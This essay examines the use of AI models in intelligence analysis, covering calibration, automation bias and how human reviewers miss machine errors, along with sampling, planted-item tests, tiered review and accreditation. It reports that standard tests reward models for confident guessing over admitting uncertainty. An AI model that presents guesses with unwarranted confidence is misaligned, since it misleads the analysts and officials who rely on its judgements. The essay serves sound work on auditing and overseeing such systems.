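A report can represent every source accurately and still mislead readers about how sure they should be. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. This invented record covers 400 judgements by a model, expressed in the terms from Directive 203.

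| Model's probability | Judgements | Came true | Term for the model's figure | Term that fits the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 52 | Likely | Roughly even chance |
| 75% | 100 | 58 | Likely | Likely |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | Very likely | Likely |
| 98% | 100 | 85 | Almost certain | Very likely |

This model is overconfident in every row, but the official terms hide the problem in the second row because "likely" covers both 58 and 75 percent. If the pattern is stable, the agency can correct for it by printing "likely" whenever the model gives 90 percent. The agency would need a new record after changing the model or the type of question.

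The agency needs a model that is calibrated and also gives higher probabilities before the months when missiles move. If missiles move in one month out of ten, a model that estimates a 10 percent chance every month is perfectly calibrated but provides no warning.

The agency can ask a model for a probability, or ask it the same question 100 times and count how often it gives each answer. Counting answers measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake 95 times will look 95 percent sure. The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the evidence, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. A single percentage from a model doesn't separate them. An event can be judged "very likely" with "low confidence" if, for example, the only source is a railway worker who never saw the cargo.

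Training can encourage overconfidence. OpenAI researchers, cited by EBU and BBC, argue that standard tests reward models for guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. In the broadcasters' test, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that right, outdated and premature answers come in the same confident tone, according to TRT Haber.

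OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on exam questions closely matched its accuracy before the company trained it to follow instructions, but less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is now very old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable record for a 2026 model on intelligence questions. An agency that publishes a model's "very likely" judgments therefore can't point to public evidence that they are right 80 to 95 percent of the time.

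### How often people get it wrong

None of the news tests gave the same questions to people, so a 45 percent rate of significant problems has no direct human comparison, but journalists and scholars also make errors. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, asked people named in stories from 14 US newspapers to check them, and reported in 2005 that they had found errors in 61 percent of the stories, though many were small or matters of opinion. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled 46 studies of medical papers in 2025 and found that about 17 percent of citations did not properly support the author's statement, and that about half of these errors were serious.

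The best figures for intelligence itself concern forecasts. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. When they erred, they were usually too cautious. This is a demanding standard for software, although many of the forecasts were fairly easy and one group of Canadian analysts can't represent every agency. The study doesn't show how often the reports misquoted a source. No agency seems to publish that figure for its human authors, so it is hard to decide what error rate to accept from a machine.

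### A test that would settle the dispute

An agency could use its own archive to compare machine-written reports with analysts' reports. It would choose several hundred past questions whose answers it now knows, and assemble the recordings, images and articles that were available on a particular day. The events should be more recent than the model's training data and should never have been public, or the model may remember the outcome. Analysts unfamiliar with the cases would write one set of reports from these files, and the model would write another.

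Checkers who didn't know which reports came from the model would trace every statement back to the original recording or image. They would count each of the five kinds of error and mark those serious enough to change a decision. Some files should contain known hazards, such as one claim copied by six outlets or a caveat on the last page. The checkers would also compare the probabilities in both sets of reports with what happened.

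Grading reports on accuracy alone would favour cautious ones that say little. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) offers a starting point for grading usefulness. Its criteria, drawn from 13 guidelines and interviews with 15 people who work with reports on computer attacks, include a clear main conclusion, concrete next steps and explicit assumptions. The agency could then give officials one version or the other at random, ask what they would do, and compare their choices with those of experts who had read the whole file.

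If the model's reports contained no more serious errors than the analysts' and led to equally good choices, the agency would have little reason to insist that someone read every source for questions of that kind. It would still need a large sample, because even if checkers found no serious errors in 300 reports, as many as about 1 percent of all reports could contain one.

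## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An agency can have people check its model's output for mistakes, and all sides rely on such checks at some stage. NSCAI wanted analysts to review the items that software ranks highest, CSIS wanted people to keep doing the analysis themselves, and the NSA promises to triple-check that its models' output is lawful. These safeguards offer little protection if reviewers don't notice errors.

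No public experiment appears to have given working intelligence analysts machine-written reports with known errors and counted how many they caught. Most of the evidence comes from studies of students, radiologists, cadets and members of the public. These studies are still useful because they distinguish several reasons why a careful person might miss an error.

### Accepting the software's answer

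*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem that is missing from the output (an error of omission).

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured how often students missed events during a simulated flight. Students who had a warning aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. Both groups could have seen these events on working gauges.

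Expertise helps reviewers catch wrong advice, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside a suggested grade that supposedly came from AI. They chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 46 percent.

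People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI. Checking a machine translation against the original recording takes far more effort than any task in that experiment.

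The largest study with a national-security task is also the least representative of real analysts. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person saw ten aircraft, usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then switch answers. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more once they have a little familiarity with it, then become more selective as they learn more.

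Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was right or wrong at random. The participants had also identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. An imagery analyst who has counted railway wagons for ten years has much better grounds for disagreeing with a machine.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who are closer to the people who will use these systems. It compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted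 estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

This is fairly encouraging, but the cadets were students, took the test three years after the public did, and were already better at identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but they don't claim to have proved that military training caused it. Their design also couldn't measure omissions, because participants always gave an answer before they saw any advice.

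### Rejecting a correct answer

The cadets and the public also made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials. Both groups did this far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some may simply have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system.

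A review can increase the total number of errors. Suppose software reports 1,000 vehicles and gets 950 right. A reviewer catches 30 of the 50 mistakes but also rejects 5 percent of the correct reports, or about 48. The agency now has about 68 errors instead of 50. The review may still be worthwhile if a false detection could lead to an air strike and wrongly rejecting a correct one only delays a report. But an agency that counted only the 30 catches would overestimate its reviewer's performance.

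### Long watches and rare mistakes

Reviewers' attention fades even when they don't trust the machine too much. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test modelled on the work of radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in the second. Someone who checks machine translations all afternoon may miss more errors at four o'clock than at two, though reading is more varied than watching a dial.

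People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even at the start of a shift. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage, missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one. They missed 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that letting people correct a hasty answer removed most of the effect in a simple search, but Wolfe's group still found the effect in harder searches.

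So reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Wolfe's team also tested an intermediate rate, with a tool in 10 percent of pictures, and people missed 16 percent of the tools. Nobody has established that reviewers of text behave the same way, but if they did, 1,000 statements would produce these results.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 100 | 10 |
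| Caught by the reviewer | 84 | 7 |
| Left in the report | 16 | 3 |

The better model still produces the better report. But the reviewer now reads 1,000 statements to remove 7 errors, and a manager who sees so few corrections could easily conclude that almost no errors remain.

People also tend to trust a machine more when it has a reliable record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

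### Starting from a draft

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or judgement one sees. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the asking price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the house and the neighbourhood.

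A draft report can have the same effect. If the software's draft calls a missile movement "very likely", an analyst who would have written "roughly even chance" might lower it only to "likely" and think she had made a large correction. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an early AI-assisted report of an imminent attack, which might continue to influence officials' view of the threat after analysts had judged the risk to be lower. This is plausible, but they predicted it and did not observe it.

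A draft also gives an analyst an answer when she might otherwise have admitted she didn't have one. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35 percent of the time when they worked alone and 1 percent when they could see AI advice. With money at stake, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. The money made people more willing to override the advice, but it didn't restore their willingness to say they were unsure. In intelligence work, "we don't know" is often the correct answer, and a policymaker may need to hear it.

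Reviewers probably also check a draft less carefully when it agrees with them. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts scrutinize findings less when they fit their expectations. If so, a model that had learned Israeli officers' low opinion of Hamas's abilities would have been most convincing to the officers who most underestimated Hamas.

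### Less time to look

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2026), Debora Pfaff of National Intelligence University warns that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-written text uncritically. She adds that current tradecraft does not establish how they should validate a machine's judgements. She supports both claims with argument rather than data.

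In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed as little as 7 seconds instead of 10, but they also hid more of the aircraft and came last, so the shorter time limit may explain only part of the increase.

The difficulty of a task also affects whether people catch a model's errors. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with a language model did better at routine tasks, such as spotting fraudulent emails. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against a sophisticated attacker, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions. This is a problem for anyone relying on review, because the reader most needs a second opinion on hard questions.

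### The Lavender account

The most disputed account of hurried review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

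The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues call the claim that officers decided in seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. But they make this point in a footnote and give no review times. The military does not appear to have published any either, so outsiders can't determine how long the reviews took.

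Time may not have been the main problem. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker who shared a militant's name, even if the officer spent an hour on it. And if commanders knowingly accepted a certain share of errors, the officers who followed their rules were not showing automation bias. Better-trained reviewers would have made little difference unless the commanders changed the rules.

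### What a reviewer never sees

In the earlier example, software flagged 8 of the 10 important calls. A linguist who overlooked 30 percent of those 8 would find 5 or 6. She would miss the other 2 however carefully she worked, because they are not on her list.

Reviewing drafts has the same limit. An editor who reads the cited articles in full can find an invented detail or a missing caveat. But if the model never retrieved the stationmaster's denial, the editor could check every citation, find them all correct, and approve a misleading report.

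A second reviewer at the same stage helps less than one might expect. In a flight simulation that Skitka and colleagues described in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Similarly, two officers who sign off the same report after reading the same summary could easily miss the same errors.

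### Officials and practitioners who distrust AI

Some people who work with sensitive information are wary of AI rather than too trusting. In Hughes and colleagues' exercise, 16 senior British officials discussed fictitious findings from a machine-learning system in a scenario about election security. They questioned these findings much harder than they typically would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and a minority asked for details such as how the developers had trained and tested the system.

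The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They also knew that the findings came from AI. Participants in the wider study generally thought that most final reports need only mention that analysts had used AI. If reports did only that, a minister might not know which sentence to question. The exercise also measured confidence but didn't test whether officials distrusted faulty findings more than sound ones, as a good reviewer would.

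Staff who defend computer networks have similar worries. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. As they delegated more to the models, they worried less about false alarms and more that relying on the models would make them miss attacks. Many still felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology.

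In these interviews, Thurner and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone had missed an attack. They also asked every participant to assess a list of five risks that included over-reliance, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many people would have raised over-reliance themselves.

Software that showed a confidence level for each statement might help reviewers. But Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrote in July 2025 that it was unclear how analysts use such information or how much it affects their reliance on a system.

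### Training, disagreement and feedback

Supporters of human review reply that these faults come from a lack of training, which agencies can provide. There is decent evidence that training helps, although the gains tend to be partial.

Experiencing a machine's failures during training seems to help reviewers. In a 2008 experiment by J. Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. In Skitka's study of crews, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the automation had left out. Training may therefore help least with omissions, which reviewers are already worst at catching.

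Ellison wants all-source analysts to learn what questions a tool can answer, what data its developers trained it on, and what its output represents. This is sensible, but he hasn't tested it in a trial. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background were the most inclined to switch to the machine's answer, which is a reason not to stop at a short introductory course. But they didn't assign anyone to a course, so their study can't show what effect one would have.

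Asking people to argue against an answer can make them less influenced by it. In a study published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. When the researchers also asked for reasons why the price might be wrong, the gap between the two groups' valuations shrank by about two-thirds. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for flaws in software, cites evidence that people rely on AI less blindly if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. It also reports that explanations can make over-reliance worse. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, as with a quotation and a link to its source, but an answer about a general's intentions is harder to check.

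The most relevant evidence from intelligence itself is an experiment published in 2019, in which Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 analysts either to use a standard technique for comparing competing explanations or to work without it. The analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The technique may have made their judgements less consistent, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it gives a reason not to assume that a method works just because analysts have been trained in it.

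There is better evidence that feedback helps people catch rare errors. Wolfe's team found in 2007 that people spotted more rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Intelligence agencies would have to create such practice, because feedback on real work is slow and often never comes. An analyst who approves a wrong statement about a general's loyalty may have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers the error. An agency that automates routine work may also eventually run short of people who know enough to benefit from such practice.

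### Testing analysts on an ordinary shift

An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in some of the drafts they check during normal work. The reviewers would consent to the trial in general but would not know which drafts contained planted errors, and the agency would correct those drafts before anyone outside the trial read them. The errors should include an invented detail, a missing caveat, and an important source that the software never retrieved. For comparison, similar analysts would answer the same questions from the original material without AI.

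The planted errors would have to be about as rare as real ones, or the trial would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The trial would therefore have to be fairly large. If 1 statement in 100 is wrong, the analysts must review 10,000 statements to encounter 100 errors, or 250 statements each for 40 analysts. If they caught 70 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 60 and 80 percent. The agency should also count the correct statements that analysts changed to wrong ones, and compare results between the start and end of a shift and between quiet days and a crisis.

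If reviewers caught nine in ten errors of every kind, even late in a busy shift, they would be a real safeguard, and agencies could let software draft much more. If they caught most invented details but almost no missing sources, an agency that wanted to prevent omissions would have to let analysts search the original material themselves. If they introduced more errors than they corrected in a certain kind of report, supporters of machine-first processing would have a good argument for removing human review from reports of that kind.

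## Review practices that could catch the errors

Planting errors in drafts measures how well reviewers check the text they are given. An agency needs other practices to find a call that never reached a reviewer, to stop a poor model before analysts rely on it, and to undo a report that turns out to be wrong. All of these practices take time that analysts could spend reading intelligence.

### Sampling the unread remainder

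In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document among millions, so software ranks the documents and people read only those most likely to be relevant. To check the rest, lawyers use an *elusion test*, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole discard pile, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, a guide from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence.

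Suppose a law firm has found 4,500 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. If a sample of 1,000 discarded documents contains 5 relevant ones, the discarded documents probably include about 500 relevant ones in total, and the firm has found roughly 90 percent of the relevant documents.

The test is much weaker when important items are very rare. In the invented example, the agency collects 10 million items a day, of which 100 matter, and its software flags 95 of those. Suppose analysts read 3,000 of the unflagged items and find nothing important. By a common rule of thumb, they can be 95 percent confident only that the share of important items among the unflagged ones is below 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.1 percent. That limit allows for about 10,000 missed items, when the true number is 5. The sample therefore can't rule out that the software's recall is below 1 percent.

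To be confident that there were no more than 10 misses, analysts would have to read about 2.6 million unflagged items and find nothing important. Repeating a smaller test is more practical. If analysts read 3,000 unflagged items every day for a year and found nothing important, the agency could be confident that there were no more than about 27 misses a day. But this would use 60 percent of the 5,000 items its analysts can read each day, and engineers would probably change the model before the year ended.

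People would also read more than a million messages a year that the software had ignored, and it would have been right to ignore almost all of them. That would partly undo the privacy protection that Posner saw in having computers sift the messages.

Engineers can make a good sample unreliable by using it repeatedly. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) examines a common practice in which a legal team repeatedly checks its progress against one sample and stops once the sample estimate reaches its target. Sample estimates fluctuate, so the team tends to stop when the estimate is too high. In a simplified case where every document is relevant, a team that aims to find half of them and tracks 10 sample documents will on average have found about 45 percent when it stops. An engineer who keeps lowering a threshold until recall on the test sample reaches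 95 percent has the same problem, and needs a fresh sample to estimate the final recall.

The test also relies on people judging the flagged items correctly. If a linguist wrongly dismisses a flagged call, a sample of the unread remainder can't reveal the mistake, because the call isn't in it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed.

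Random samples can also keep software from learning only from the items it selected. This matters at NGA because, according to MeriTalk, the agency feeds its analysts' observations back into its AI systems.

### Looking where misses are likely

An agency can find more misses by concentrating its review on items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 3 of the 5 daily misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged items. Analysts who read 3,000 of those items, chosen at random, each day would find a miss about every two days. If they drew the 3,000 from all the unread items, they would need almost two years on average to find one.

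The method won't find calls in a dialect that the transcription software turns into nonsense, because those calls score close to zero. A second model might find them if engineers build it differently, for example to work directly from the recording instead of from the first model's transcript. Analysts would then review the calls that the second model ranks high and the first ranks low.

As with separate sources, the two models will rarely miss the same important call if their failures are unrelated. But their failures will often be related if they learned from the same data. The second model would also add as many as 10,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1 percent, so the analysts would have time to review only the calls on which the models disagree most.

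Breast screening offers evidence about second checkers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI examined each mammogram separately from two radiologists, who couldn't see its result. If the AI score was high enough, the scan went to a conference of radiologists even when neither of the two had flagged it. The study found that this worked better than conventional reading.

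A newer version of the same model may not be different enough to catch the older one's errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent with the older one. For cancers that doctors diagnosed only after a clear screening, the share stayed at about 45 percent. The upgrade helped most with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

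Changing the sensor is another way to get an independent check. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a trial that randomly assigned some women to have an MRI scan when their mammograms were clear but their AI scores were in the top 6.9 percent. An intelligence agency could similarly use a radar satellite to image a railway yard where one model detected nothing but a second did, though it would have to give up an image of somewhere else.

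### Planting known items

An agency can measure recall directly by putting items it knows are important into the stream and counting how many the software flags. For example, two linguists might record a staged call about missiles, in the right dialect and over a poor line, and feed the recording in at the first stage. The result would cover transcription, translation and ranking together, so nobody would have to multiply the contractors' separate figures.

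If the software flags 285 of 300 planted items, its recall for such items is 95 percent, give or take about 2.5 points. A random sample of the unread remainder would have to be impractically large to match that precision. Testing with planted items also doesn't require anyone to read strangers' messages.

The figure holds only for items like those planted. Linguists can't stage a call about a weapon nobody has heard of, or use a code word they haven't learned. Staged calls may also be too clear or too dramatic, which would make the software look better than it is.

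An average can also hide a serious weakness. The 285 flagged items might consist of all 270 in common dialects and only 15 of the 30 in a mountain dialect, where recall would be 50 percent. Thirty items are also too few to measure recall precisely. If the software had flagged 27 of them, its true recall for that dialect could still be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent.

The main danger of planting test items is that someone mistakes one for real intelligence. Each item needs a hidden tag, and a program that removes the item after the software has ranked it but before an analyst can cite it. Airport security tests screeners with a comparable system, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and then displays a notice that the image was a test. An agency could similarly test its software and its analysts together by leaving the item in place until an analyst has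 responded.

### Letting possible harm set the review point

No agency can check everything with equal care. Under *tiered review*, an agency decides when a person first checks the machine's work based on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. NGA's directors have endorsed the principle. Whitworth named targeting, warning and navigation as areas that may need a human check, and Bredenkamp says people will stay "in the loop on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). Neither statement establishes which products need human review or what the reviewer must do. The table shows how such rules might work for three products.

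| Product | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | When a person first looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map update, such as a new forest road | A driver loses time | Usually, in the next version | After release, on a sample |
| Warning report | Troops may move, and the other side may respond | Partly | At once, while readers have only an unverified alert |
| Strike nomination, a proposal to attack a target | People may die | No | Before anyone can approve it |

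NGA used automation to make 7,500 maps covering Latin America within eight weeks. Whitworth said that each map took 20 minutes instead of about two months. Checking each one for an hour would have required about 23 people working full time for the eight weeks. Checking a sample after release is reasonable for forest roads, as long as users can report mistakes.

Errors in some map updates can be dangerous. Whitworth told reporters that NGA's models pick out new obstacles near airfields and newly discovered underwater mountains (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). A ship or aircraft may hit an obstacle that software wrongly deletes, whereas a wrongly added one causes only an unnecessary detour. An agency could therefore let software add hazards immediately but require a person to approve every deletion.

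Delaying a warning can do as much damage as getting it wrong, so the software might send its alert to the duty analyst and the commander at the same time, with a clear note that nobody has checked it. The analyst would open the original call and photograph, search for evidence against the warning, and confirm or withdraw it within half an hour. She would catch many mistranslations and miscounts. But the commander might act on the alert immediately, or it might still influence him after she has withdrawn it.

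Before a strike, two people should separately identify the target from the original imagery, at least one of them without seeing the software's label. They should also check who is nearby and, in cases like the disputed Syrian attack, who is inside the vehicle. If each check took both people ten minutes, a cell of 20 could handle 60 nominations an hour. Army leaders want a thousand decisions an hour. Many of those would be decisions not to strike, but the gap is still large, and some mobile launchers would escape during the checks.

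Products can also move between tiers. An address that matters little on a street map needs a new check when someone uses it to choose a target. In May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

Tiered review cannot catch a missile shipment that no model noticed, because there is no intelligence product to assign to a tier. An agency that relies on tiers still needs sampling or planted items.

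### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best test of tiered review comes from medicine. In the MASAI trial, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

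*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) report the final results, which cover two years of follow-up. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next is due, and sensitivity is the medical term for recall.

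| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In an interim analysis, AI support had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The clinics found more cancers with this lower workload, and false alarms among healthy women did not rise noticeably.

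The 12 percent fall in interval cancers reported by ecancer is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial's stated aim was to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse, and it did. Some of the 76 extra cancers detected might never have harmed anyone, as with some cancers found in any screening programme.

Radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of sending each scan to the right number of readers. All the sites used the same AI system and type of mammography device, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

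At least one radiologist still read every scan in the MASAI trial. The trial is good evidence that an agency can reserve its second reader for the items that most need one, but not that it can safely leave items unread.

Automated screening is easier to check in medicine than in intelligence. A cancer that screening misses is usually found later, so researchers could count most of the errors within two years, but many of the things intelligence systems miss are never discovered. An army may also repaint its launchers to evade new detection software, whereas tumours don't adapt to the software used to detect them.

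Cancer is also far more common than important intelligence. Doctors diagnosed about 8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 1 important item per 100,000 in the invented example. Even so, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the increase in detected cancers was still not statistically significant after the first 80,033 women. The agency would have to determine which of 42 million items were important to find as many important items as MASAI found cancers in its AI group.

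### Tracing each statement to the original

*Provenance* is the recorded path from a statement in a report back to its original source. It helps a reviewer find invented details, wording stronger than the source's, and citations that don't support the text. For the sentence "the shipment reached the yard on Thursday", the path would run from the report to the English translation, the transcript, and the exact seconds of the recording. It would also include the version of each model that handled the call and any changes an analyst made.

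*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief by practitioners who are building a private intelligence team around AI, proposes that every item carry a record of its source, the action the system took to find it, and the analysts' decisions about it. If the record also identifies where a claim started, software can count six copies of one railway worker's remark as a single source.

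The same practitioners want to keep every judgement as the analyst first made it and score it later. They suggest the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. An analyst who gave missile movements a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if the missiles moved and 0.49 if they didn't, and a lower average is better. They acknowledge that their method has no long track record yet.

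Checking takes time even when the links work. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of 30 statements, the report will take her two and a half hours, and she may need a linguist for the recordings. She could start with the statements that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. She won't be able to trace some statements all the way back because she isn't cleared to see the source. Tracing citations also won't reveal a relevant source that the report doesn't cite.

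### Keeping what nobody has read

An agency that keeps its unread items can use them to investigate its failures, as well as search old traffic again. After a surprise, it can check the archive to see whether the software missed a clue or the agency never collected one, since those problems need different remedies.

Hospitals re-examine old scans once they know how a case ended. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who had later developed interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In a Swiss programme, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found that radiologists who looked again at 119 such cases could see signs of cancer in 37.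 They saw none in the other 82, so a more careful reader would probably not have helped those women. People who know the outcome find clues more easily, so 37 may overstate how many cancers a careful reader could have caught at the time.

To learn from past misses, an agency must keep the scores and model versions as well as the items. Otherwise it may find a missed item but not know why the software ranked it so low.

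Storage costs money, but privacy is the stronger objection, because the archive consists mostly of messages that nobody has found a reason to keep. A US law from 2014 generally sets a five-year limit on how long agencies can keep private communications that they collect without a court order. The exceptions include encrypted messages and calls in which every party is foreign. An agency could reduce the intrusion by letting analysts open older items only for an approved search.

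### Accrediting models before use

Accreditation is meant to keep poorly tested models from reaching analysts. In August 2024 NGA announced a pilot called AGAIM (Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models), which covers computer vision and generative AI. Whitworth told DefenseScoop that a wrong identification might require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one that NGA Maven uses and one from another intelligence agency. It had also set criteria for a "model card", a standard description of a model.

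NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". A model can therefore pass because its developers tested it well, and the public definition sets no minimum recall. Accreditation is still useful, since a commander could learn from a good model card that nobody had tested the detector in snow.

Accreditation has to keep up with frequent model updates. Whitworth said that GAMBLER, the system that sends detections to soldiers' handheld devices, lets units train a new model in the field within hours or days. If accreditation takes a month, the unit will have to use the new model without approval or keep the old one. Whitworth promised a swift, repeatable process, but accrediting two models in nine months is a slow start, though the agency may have sped up since then. Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry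 Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*, links a July 2026 request to industry with NGA's work on accreditation, but the details of the request are classified.

NSPM-11's general duty to test AI permits a scheme of this kind but does not require one. An agency could make accreditation more informative by including the results of planted-item tests and repeating the tests after every update.

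### Software that challenges a draft

Machines can also check people's work. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) to improve analysts' draft reports. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the software should point analysts to important evidence they haven't considered and help them work out which explanation has the strongest support. This would address omissions, the errors that human reviewers are worst at catching.

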